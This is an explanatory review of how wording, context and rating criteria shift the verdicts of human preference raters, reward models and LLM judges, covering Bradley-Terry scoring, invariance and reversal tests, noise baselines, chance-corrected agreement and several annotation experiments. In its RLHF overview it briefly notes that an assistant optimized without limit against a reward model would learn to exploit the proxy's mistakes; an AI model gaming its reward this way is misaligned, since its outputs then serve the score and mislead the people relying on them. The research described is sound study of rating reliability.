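# How framing, context and stated criteria change the judgments of AI reward models and preference raters

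## How judgments of AI answers are made, used and tested for sensitivity

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn part of their behaviour from comparisons. A person, or a program standing in for one, looks at two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these choices and use them to train the assistant to give the kind of answers that were preferred. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anything that influences the choices can therefore affect how the assistant behaves, even if nobody intended it to.

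A preference rater is a person, or a model used in place of one, that chooses the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Framing, context and stated criteria can each change the rater's verdict even when the answers stay the same. Framing is the wording of a question or prompt, as distinct from what it asks for. Context is information other than the request itself, such as who the user is or what the verdict will be used for. Stated criteria are written instructions on what to judge by, ranging from a single principle to a rubric, which lists several criteria with levels or points for each. A rater may also give a holistic judgment, which is one overall verdict based on the rater's own view of what counts and how much. Raters may still judge this way after receiving criteria.

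### From a choice to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the method, divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests, largely by having it imitate good example answers. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and gives a number that is higher for answers raters would probably have chosen. In the last step, the language model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and optimizing the score without limit would teach the language model to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

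Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred this longer answer. The training example records the question, the two answers and the winner, but not the reason for the choice. The rater may have chosen the answer for its accuracy, its length or its note of caution, and which of these training rewards depends on the pattern across many such choices.

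RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward an assistant for results that a program can check. Preference judgments matter most for tone, style and other qualities that cannot be checked against a correct answer. Raters' judgments of these qualities are presumably also the easiest to influence.

### What a reward model's number means

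To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that gives a single number. They train it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the two answers, and r(x,A) for the score of answer A under that prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

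Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.0 in favour of A gives 73%. If rewording the request moves the gap to −0.5, the probability falls to 38% and the verdict flips to B. Training adjusts the model to give high probabilities to the answers people chose. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each recorded choice is −log logistic(r(x,chosen) − r(x,rejected)). If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1.0 and 0.97 at a gap of −0.5.

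Only the gap enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, contains a short proof that adding any function of the prompt, c(x), to the reward leaves every preference probability the same. The shift cancels:

[r(x,A) + c(x)] − [r(x,B) + c(x)] = r(x,A) − r(x,B).

If a reward model scores answers A and B at 4.0 and 3.0 under one wording of a request, and at −2.0 and −3.0 under another, both scores drop by six points but the probability that A wins stays at 73%. The drop is no evidence that the preference has changed. It also does not affect the trained assistant, because c(x) adds the same amount to every answer the assistant could give to that prompt. For the same reason, a score of 4.0 for an answer about cooking and 2.0 for an answer about tax does not show that the cooking answer is better.

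*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured the size of these shifts in six reward models. On one set of rated answers, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in a model's scores, while the human ratings of the same answers hardly varied from prompt to prompt. On a different set, where some prompts did have better answers than others, each model's scores were used to pick the best 30% of answers from the whole pool. Subtracting an estimate of each prompt's average score made the picks worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Raw scores thus carried some useful information across prompts, but pairwise training does not guarantee this. An experiment on framing is more reliable if it measures score gaps or rankings among answers under one prompt, then tests whether those change when the prompt does.

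### How an LLM judge differs

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to compare or score answers. Lambert reprints a widely used set of instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. Under these instructions, the judge must be impartial, consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and disregard the length and order of the answers. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict of A, B or a tie.

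A standard reward model scores each answer separately, using a standard of quality learned in training and stored in its weights. An LLM judge usually reads both answers together, and part of its standard is text that anyone can edit. This makes a judge more adaptable, but the wording of its instructions and the order of the answers may also influence its judgments in unwanted ways, which cannot happen with a standard reward model. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since some reward models also take a piece of context z as input and compute r(x,z,y) for an answer y. Many developers also use LLM judges to produce comparisons for training, though Lambert notes that judges tend to do worse than reward models on tests designed for reward models.

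### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

A good rater should be sensitive to some changes and not others. For example, a user might ask how vaccines work. Answer A describes antigens and memory cells over several paragraphs, while answer B compares the immune system to a guard dog that learns the smell of a burglar. A is plausibly better for an adult asking a general question. If the user asks for an explanation that a six-year-old could follow, the rater should prefer B. But if the user only rewords the general question slightly, the rater should still prefer A, because the request hasn't changed.

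There is a test for each of these cases. An invariance test changes something that should not matter and counts how many verdicts change. A reversal test changes something that should reverse the preference and counts how many verdicts follow. Three imaginary raters show why it takes both:

| Rater | "How do vaccines work?" | "Could you tell me how vaccines work?" | "Explain to a six-year-old how vaccines work." | Invariance test | Reversal test |
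|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prompt and always prefers more detail | A | A | A | Pass | Fail |
| Switches whenever the original wording changes | A | B | B | Fail | Pass |
| Follows the request | A | A | B | Pass | Pass |

A rater that ignores the prompt gets a perfect invariance score, but it also misses changes to the prompt that should affect its judgment. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports experiments in which reward models scored worked solutions with the question removed. Scores generally changed less than when steps of the solution were removed. This suggests that a reward model can do much of its scoring without the prompt, though the evidence is limited because a worked solution often reveals what the question was.

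Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, applied both tests to LLM judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and decide whether it complied with a written safety policy. For the invariance test, they rewrote the policy without changing its meaning, for instance by moving the exceptions into a section at the front. For the reversal test, they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, which should turn some "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. Across four judges, this replacement flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. Rewrites with the same meaning flipped up to 9.1% more verdicts than running the judge again did. Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges cannot tell meaningful changes from meaningless ones. That seems too strong, because the judges responded much more to the real change.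 But a judge that changes even a few verdicts in a hundred because an exception moved is still responding to something other than the agent's conduct.

Both tests depend on a prior human judgment. For a rewording test, someone has to decide that two wordings mean the same, and small differences are easy to miss, such as the different thresholds set by "must not" and "should avoid". Weng and colleagues had three annotators check every supposedly equivalent rewrite on six aspects of meaning, including the scope of the rule and its exceptions. For a reversal test, people have to agree on which answer should win after the change, and for many requests they will not. Counting flips also misses smaller changes. If a rewording shrinks a reward gap from 3.0 to 0.2, the predicted probability falls from 95% to 55% but the flip count stays the same, so it helps to report the gaps as well.

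### Noise baselines

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four LLM judges ten times on identical inputs, with temperature, the setting that controls random variation in a model's output, at zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still flipped its verdict on about 5% of comparisons, and the rate was about 40% on comparisons where its verdict ever changed. Across the four judges, the rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an invariance test, a 5% change in verdicts after a rewording could therefore be noise for Gemini 2.5 Pro but would be far outside the noise for Claude Haiku 4.5.

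A study therefore needs a noise baseline for each judge, obtained by repeating the unchanged prompt. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times and subtracted:

excess flips = share of verdicts that change after the rewording − share that change on an identical rerun.

In a smaller study, *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models judge each of 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times at ordinary settings. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%, or about 7 runs in 50. Setting the temperature to zero cut it to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The order of the answers varied at random between runs in the main experiment, so part of the 13.6% may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first. When Yagubyan reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning, the majority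 verdict over 20 runs changed in 5 of 20 cases. Yagubyan estimates that a majority of 20 runs matches the majority of 50 about 97% of the time, so noise would account for one or two of the changes. The wording probably had an effect, but 20 cases are too few to say how large.

For reward models, the noise comes more from training than from scoring. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored the same answers with three reward models on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, and the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. But retraining a small reward model with the same configuration reversed the order of 15% to 19% of answer pairs. A finding about a single reward model may therefore partly reflect the particular training run that produced it.

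### Agreement corrected for chance

Many experiments report how often two raters agree, or how often one rater agrees with itself. The raw percentage can mislead, because raters who choose without looking at the answers will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If two raters each pick the first answer 90% of the time, independently of one another and of what the answers contain, they agree on 82% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and their kappa is zero.

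Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed both raw agreement and kappa for 21 LLM judges. On JudgeBench, a test whose labels rest on objective correctness, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the label 66.7% of the time. Its kappa was only 0.31, because chance alone gets about half the labels right when there are two possible winners. Yagubyan's two judges agreed with each other on 76% of questions, for a kappa of 0.51. A related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, can handle more than two sets of verdicts, so it suits repeated runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), three LLM judges each ran three times on MT-Bench. Their alphas for agreement with themselves were between 0.27 and 0.56, well below the 0.8 that researchers commonly accept as good.

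High self-agreement does not prove good judgment either. Two of the judges that Norman and colleagues examined had a self-agreement above 0.95 but clearly favored answers in one position. With Qwen 3 8B, the more extreme of the two, answers in one position got about 69% of the wins, even though each pair appeared in both orders. Reruns cannot reveal this bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself every time. Swapping the order of the answers, which is itself an invariance test, does reveal it.

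## What human raters do when the question, the guidelines or their training change

Developers can steer human raters by rewording the question, giving them written guidelines or training them beforehand. To measure the effect of any of these, an experiment has to keep the material the same and change only the instructions. Researchers have done this with people who labelled tweets, photographs and short texts, or compared routes in a simple game. These tasks are quite different from judging chatbot answers, but they are easier to control, and in the game the researchers could calculate which route was better by a given standard.

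### Detailed guidelines and agreement

People often disagree about whether a tweet is hateful. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for collecting labels on questions like this. Researchers who want to know what different people think use descriptive annotation, where disagreement is useful information. A company that wants to enforce its own content policy needs prescriptive annotation, where everyone should apply the same definition and disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear. Röttger and colleagues complain that many datasets fall between the two, because the labellers get a brief definition and fill in the rest themselves.

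To illustrate the difference, they randomly assigned 60 people in the UK to three groups of 20 that differed only in the instructions they received. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets in the same order as hateful or not hateful. The tweets were deliberately hard cases from an earlier dataset, in which three labellers had split two to one on each of them.

| Group | Question | Criteria provided | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
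|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, and it corrects for agreement expected by chance. In the descriptive group, an agreement of 73.9% with a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement, which happens when roughly four in five labels are the same. Most of the group's agreement therefore came from one label being much more common than the other.

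The control group is the most informative. Its members got the more formal question and a definition of hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, but they agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions did. The two groups also did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. People seem to have kept judging by their own standards despite the formal question and short definition. The detailed guidelines therefore probably account for most of the rise to 0.78. However, the prescriptive group's prompt also asked people to disregard their personal feelings, and the control group's prompt did not. That one sentence seems unlikely to have had such a large effect, but it may have contributed.

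The kappa of 0.78 shows that the guidelines made people's labels more alike, but not that the labels were right. A guideline that counted every tweet over 100 characters as hateful would produce almost perfect agreement on useless labels. People can also agree without applying the guidelines as intended, since 20 people can misread an unclear sentence in the same way. Testing for this would require comparing their labels with those of the people who wrote the guidelines. Low agreement in the descriptive group could reflect real differences of opinion or carelessness, and Röttger and colleagues note that kappa cannot separate the two. They argue that, for this kind of labelling, kappa can at best measure how subjective the task is.

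They also warn that no guidelines cover every case, so people have to use their own judgment where there are gaps. A developer who asks raters for the more "helpful" answer and adds a sentence on what that means may be in much the same position as the researchers were with the control group, because the raters still decide for themselves much of what counts as helpful.

### Rewordings, examples and definitions

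The hate speech experiment compared whole sets of instructions, so it cannot show which parts mattered. *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) varied smaller pieces. It used 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, each shown with its correct label or answer. Three people marked the words in each text that were important for reaching that label or answer.

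Chiang and Lee gave some participants only vague instructions, in one of four wordings. These asked them to mark important "words" or "parts", and described importance either as supporting the answer or as being critical for predicting it. The study found no meaningful pattern in how the four wordings affected the results. Examples had a clearer effect, with people marking more words after seeing sample texts with whole phrases marked than after seeing samples with only key words marked. A precise definition had the strongest effect. When the instructions said that a word was important if removing it would lower the reader's confidence in the answer, people marked the fewest words in both sets of texts.

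The examples changed what people marked but did not make them agree with one another more. The precise definition raised agreement, but only for some of the material. A reader who saw only kappa, which measures agreement, would therefore have missed the effect of the examples. Instructions can shift a whole group's standard without reducing its members' disagreement about individual cases.

An instruction also has no effect on people who do not read it. In an earlier part of the study, Chiang and Lee recruited online workers whose past employers had approved more than 80% of their work. About 17% of the responses to the common-sense questions had no words marked, although Chiang and Lee had warned in the instructions that they would reject blank responses. Among workers with approval rates above 95%, the share was about 1.7%. Even some workers with the platform's highest qualification consistently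 did poor work. Chiang and Lee hand-picked reliable workers to compare instructions, so the same examples and definitions would probably have less effect on ordinary online workers.

### Separate criteria and overall verdicts

Guidelines often break a judgment into parts, which assumes that people who judge the parts would reach the same verdict as people who judge the whole. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for forum comments. Each rule named three features, any one of which broke the rule. For instance, a dog violated the policy if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

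One group looked at photographs of dogs and answered a yes-or-no question about each feature, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule for them, counting a violation if a person had answered yes for any feature. Another group read the rule, said whether the dog violated it, and then indicated which features justified the verdict. The researchers tested the other three rules in the same way. Each rule had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people per group judged each one.

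The two procedures should give the same result, because the rule depends only on the three features, but the feature questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It was widest for contested items. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of all meal photographs, and on 63% of those where at least 20% of the feature-based verdicts had disagreed with the rest.

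Only 3.5% of forum comments showed a significant difference. The researchers' significance threshold lets through up to 5% by chance, so this figure is no evidence that the procedure changed the verdict on any particular comment. The average for comments did differ between the groups, which is the evidence of an effect.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether people who read the rule judged differently because they had more context. A dog may seem larger to someone who knows that it will live in an apartment. The researchers gave a third group the feature questions along with their purpose, such as whether the dog would suit small indoor spaces. This group's verdicts still differed from those of the people who had judged violations directly. In smaller checks, verdicts did not change significantly when people judged compliance instead of violation, or when they gave the verdict before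 rather than after considering the features.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule has been broken, because wrongly saying that a dog violates the rule could harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes the dog. The way the researchers combined the answers may also have contributed. If people wrongly report each of three absent features 5% of the time, independently, about 14% of dogs that meet the rule will be labelled as violations (1 − 0.95³). A person who gives a single verdict has only one chance to make such a mistake. This is probably not the whole explanation, because people who judged violations also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. But anyone who had just decided that a dog met the rule also had a reason not to report a feature that would break it.

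The gap carried over to image and text classifiers that Balagopalan and colleagues trained on each set of labels and tested against people's direct verdicts. The classifiers trained on feature labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. On average, the loss of accuracy matched that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, training a small language model on direct verdicts instead of feature labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1%.

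These accuracy figures treat the direct verdicts as correct, which makes sense if the goal is to predict how people would rule. If the goal is to apply the rule exactly as written, the feature labels might be the better standard. The researchers say it is an open question which procedure is right when the facts are ambiguous.

A developer collecting preference ratings could ask raters to score each answer's accuracy, tone and safety separately and then add up the scores, or could ask which answer is better overall. The experiment gives some reason to expect the two methods to lead to different winners, especially when the answers are close, but it did not test this directly because no participant compared two answers.

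### Two standards in a delivery game

Unlike these studies, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) examined comparisons. The researchers asked people to compare short paths taken by a delivery van in a grid-based game, and tried to make their choices follow one of two standards. The two standards often favour different paths, so the experiment works much like a reversal test. The researchers first taught every participant the game's scoring system. They aimed to influence only how people turned their view of what earns points into a preference, without changing that view.

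The standards are called partial return and regret. Partial return is the number of points that the van earns on the path itself. Regret is the number of points that the path costs the van compared with the best possible play:

regret = best possible total from the start − (points on the path + best possible points afterwards).

Suppose each move loses 1 point, each coin is worth 1 point and can be collected once, and reaching the destination earns 50 points. The van starts six moves from its destination, so the best possible total is −6 + 50 = 44. One path takes it three moves closer, and another takes it three moves further away but past two coins.

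| Path | Points on the path | Best possible points afterwards | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | −3 + 50 = 47 | 44 | 0 |
| Away from it, past two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | −9 + 50 = 41 | 40 | 4 |

The path with the coins has the higher partial return (−1 against −3), but the path towards the destination has the lower regret, because it wastes nothing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who judges by partial return would choose the coins 88% of the time, and someone who judges by regret would choose them only 2% of the time.

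To work out the points behind people's choices, the learning algorithm has to assume that people judge by one of these standards. Most work assumes partial return. If people judge by regret instead, they will choose the path towards the destination, and the algorithm will wrongly assign more points to the squares on that path than to the coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of bringing people's choices closer to a standard. They showed people each path's partial return or regret, trained people to use one of the two, or changed only the question. Each experiment had an untreated control group. The percentages below are the share of choices that matched the standard, first in the control group and then in the treated group.

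| Change | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the statistic | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Question only | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the statistic worked for both standards, even though the researchers never told people to use it. About a quarter of choices still did not match the number on the screen. This method would not be usable in practice because it requires knowing the true rewards, which the algorithm is trying to learn.

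Training people to judge paths by either partial return or regret worked in the game they had trained on. They learned to calculate the relevant quantity, studied a worked example and practised with feedback on whether their choices were correct. The partial-return group followed their standard about as closely as the regret group followed theirs, although their average agreement with it was only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), against 6.3 for the regret group. So people can apply a standard that they only partly share. The question also changed, however, so the effect does not come purely from training. The control group was asked which path they preferred, while the partial-return group was asked which had the highest "score so far".

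In a further experiment, people trained on the delivery game, then judged paths in a space game with different scoring. Training on partial return carried over, but training on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since people trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations. There was also less room for improvement, as 73% of the control group's choices already matched regret. People seem to consider where a path leads as well as what it earns, even without being told to.

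Changing the question alone had a smaller effect. Compared with the control question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" raised the match with partial return by about 10 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not significantly change the match with regret. The wording may have been ineffective, or people may already have been answering the control question in much the same way.

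### An unintended shift

In another version of the game, the van could enter tunnels and come out at a random location, so the quality of a decision could differ from the quality of its result. Suppose the van is two moves from its destination and enters a tunnel. This is a bad decision because the van will probably come out further away. If it comes out right next to the destination, the path still has high regret, but its result is good. The researchers used a third standard, change in expected return, to measure the result. This standard adds the points on the path to the best expected points from where the van ends up, then subtracts the best expected points from the start.

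Each group had ten people. To encourage one group to judge by results, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" This did not significantly increase the fit with change in expected return. It did significantly increase the fit with regret, the standard for judging decisions, though the researchers had not intended this. The question about "better decision-making", which they had designed to encourage judgments based on regret, lowered the share of choices matching regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, but this difference was not significant.

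The unexpected result could be a fluke, given the small groups and the number of comparisons. But it also shows that a question can affect people in ways its writers don't expect. The researchers had chosen the questions for the original game by ranking several candidates and voting. Their votes reflected what they thought each question would do, so its actual effect has to be tested on raters.

### What the learned rewards gained

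Getting raters to follow a standard more closely is useful mainly if it helps the algorithm learn better rewards. To test whether it does, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues divided each group's choices into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward function from each set, and calculated how well a van would perform if it maximized those rewards. They counted a result as near-optimal if the van's performance was more than 90% of the way from random play to the best possible play.

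Showing people the statistic led to near-optimal results more often for both standards, except at the largest size, where partial return only equalled the control group. Changing the question also helped for both standards in the original game. In the version with random tunnels, it helped for change in expected return but gave mixed results for regret.

Training people on regret helped, but training them on partial return led to worse learned rewards than no training, even though their choices matched that standard much better. The likely reason is that points added equally to every move can cancel out of a comparison. If two paths both last three moves, adding 2 points to every move adds 6 to each total and leaves the difference unchanged. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt is harmless when training a chat assistant, but in this game the extra points change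 the best strategy. A move that used to lose 1 point now gains 1, so the van can collect points forever by never arriving.

Comparisons in which one path ends early can reveal the extra points, but the randomly generated paths provided too few useful ones. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the destination early, the rewards learned under partial return improved for every group. Raters can follow their instructions well and still produce poor training data if they are shown the wrong comparisons.

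The results from the space game are harder to explain, because training people on regret led to better learned rewards even though their choices matched regret no better than the control group's did. The researchers judged all these improvements by looking at performance curves, without a statistical test, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

### Small groups and excluded participants

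The experiment on question wording had only nine people per group. Each person judged 50 pairs of paths, which gave between 434 and 442 usable choices per group. The statistical tests treat these choices as independent observations, but 50 choices by one person are less informative than one choice each by 50 people. One participant with an unusual way of judging could noticeably shift a group's result, and people's ratings can also vary from one occasion to the next. The significant result for "immediate outcomes" is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the choices were independent.

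The researchers also excluded anyone who scored too low on a quiz about the game, or who preferred a path that ended in a collision with a sheep, the worst possible outcome, over one that did not. This removed 33 of the 60 people in the question experiment. The results therefore describe people who understood the game well, and careless or confused raters might react to the question differently.

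The exclusions in the training experiment were also uneven. The researchers removed 9 of 19 people from each of the control and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start, but they may no longer be comparable if different kinds of people are removed from each. Perhaps the regret training also taught people more about the game, so that some passed who would have failed in the control group. Part of the difference between the groups would then come from who remained. This objection is weaker for the partial-return training, because the exclusion rate was the same as in the control group and the increase was much larger.

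### From games to chatbot answers

Judging a chatbot's answer differs from judging the game because participants can learn the game's scoring system, while no agreed points system exists for a good explanation or a tactful reply. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also point out that the distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears when a rater compares single answers to a single request. It could matter more for assistants that carry out long tasks, where an early step may look unproductive but lead to a better result. Chatbot raters also usually know that they are helping to train an AI, which may change their choices.

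*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, four to nine at a time. OpenAI chose them with a screening test, trained them, gave them detailed written instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

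Sometimes the most helpful answer was not the most truthful or the least harmful, for example when a user asked for something dangerous. OpenAI told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first while it was collecting training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". Suppose a user asks for a persuasive article claiming that a safe vaccine causes illness, and a contractor compares a fluent article with an answer explaining that the claim is false. The same contractor would probably prefer the article under the training instructions and the explanation under the evaluation instructions.

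The reward model was therefore trained on judgments made under different priorities from those used in the evaluations. In those evaluations, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so the mismatch did not prevent a large improvement. But Ouyang and colleagues did not report having people judge the same answers under both sets of instructions, so we don't know how many verdicts the change reversed. The number may have been small, since most requests were for ordinary tasks such as writing and brainstorming, where the criteria seldom conflict.

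The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. If chance agreement is 50% and ties are ignored, these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Both are well below the 0.78 that Röttger and colleagues got with detailed guidelines, though ranking answers to open-ended requests is a different task from labelling tweets. The instructions also left contractors to infer what each user wanted and to use their own best judgment about truthfulness and harm.

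OpenAI also changed one of its questions during the project. At first, contractors had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful". This required too much guessing about how people would use the answer, so the team replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content, denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. If the results of Balagopalan and colleagues apply here too, combining the contractors' judgments on these questions would not always give the same verdict as asking them about harm overall.

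## Whether human ratings stay the same when the same thing is asked again or differently

The experiments on instructions mostly compared groups of people, so they could not show whether one person would give the same rating twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argue that raters often would not, so some ratings record no preference at all. They criticize AI researchers for debating how to combine the ratings of people who disagree without first checking that each rating reflects a preference.

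### Answers without opinions

The argument draws on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

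In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people sometimes choose one gamble over another but bid more for the one they rejected, which is called a preference reversal. For example, someone might choose a very likely win of $4 over a one-in-three chance of $16, yet offer more money for the second gamble. Slovic later argued that people often don't have a preference ready when asked, and build one from whatever considerations come to mind.

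The wording of a question can influence which considerations people weigh when they answer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described such framing effects in 1981. In an example given by Ghafouri and colleagues, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one chatbot answer is plainly better than another. They expect preferences to be less stable when raters judge harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

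### Four kinds of rating

They sort ratings into four kinds. The examples below are all cases where one person gave different scores to the same answer.

| Kind | What happened | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater had no preference but had to answer | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater formed a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
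| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps not yet a settled one | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks. A developer can ask for the same rating at a different time, reword the item without changing its meaning, or change the order in which things appear. The fourth check looks at whether a person takes a coherent position across different items that involve the same value. On a 100-point scale, the first three checks can use the same formula:

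consistency = share of repeated items whose two ratings differ by no more than 15 points.

Someone who rates 20 items twice and stays within 15 points on 14 of them has a consistency of 0.7. Low consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order suggests careless rating. The rewording check is an invariance test applied to people. Asking again in the same words measures how much ratings vary when the wording stays the same, which gives a noise baseline for that test.

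The checks cannot identify the kinds with certainty. A rater who considers two answers equally good but has to pick one may choose differently each time, and so look like someone with no opinion. The checks also miss raters who consistently apply different meanings. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and only interviews or comparisons between groups would reveal the difference.

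### Identical answers in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, the feedback dataset that supplied the example about the South African president. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people talked with 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message and rated up to four answers, each from a different model, on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that raters couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which gave two answers at each later turn. Raters received no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

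Ghafouri and colleagues compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave for nearly identical prompts. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found 136 such pairs among 683 (19.9%). But the answers were identical in only 65 of the 136. In the other 71, the answers differed at least slightly, so the different scores may have been justified.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure may come from a larger pool of pairs. In a robustness check in the same paper, which covers about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent. This pool may consist mainly of pairs of answers to the same message, since PRISM's 8,011 opening messages, with up to four answers each, produce up to 48,066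 such pairs. If so, a person who rated a good answer 80 and a bad answer 40 would count as inconsistent.

The best evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the prompt, answer and model were the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this was partly a result of the method, because the coders considered whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content and decided that nobody could have one about a greeting.

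These cases also probably don't measure stability over time. The chosen model gave two answers at every later turn, so it may sometimes have produced the same answer twice, and the rater would have seen both copies together. This seems likely for examples such as a reply to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", which one person scored 100 and 50. Several of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, so some people may have scored one copy and left the other slider in the middle. Even ratings from different conversations were probably made close together in time, because the whole task took 70 minutes on average, whereas Converse's respondents had months between answers.

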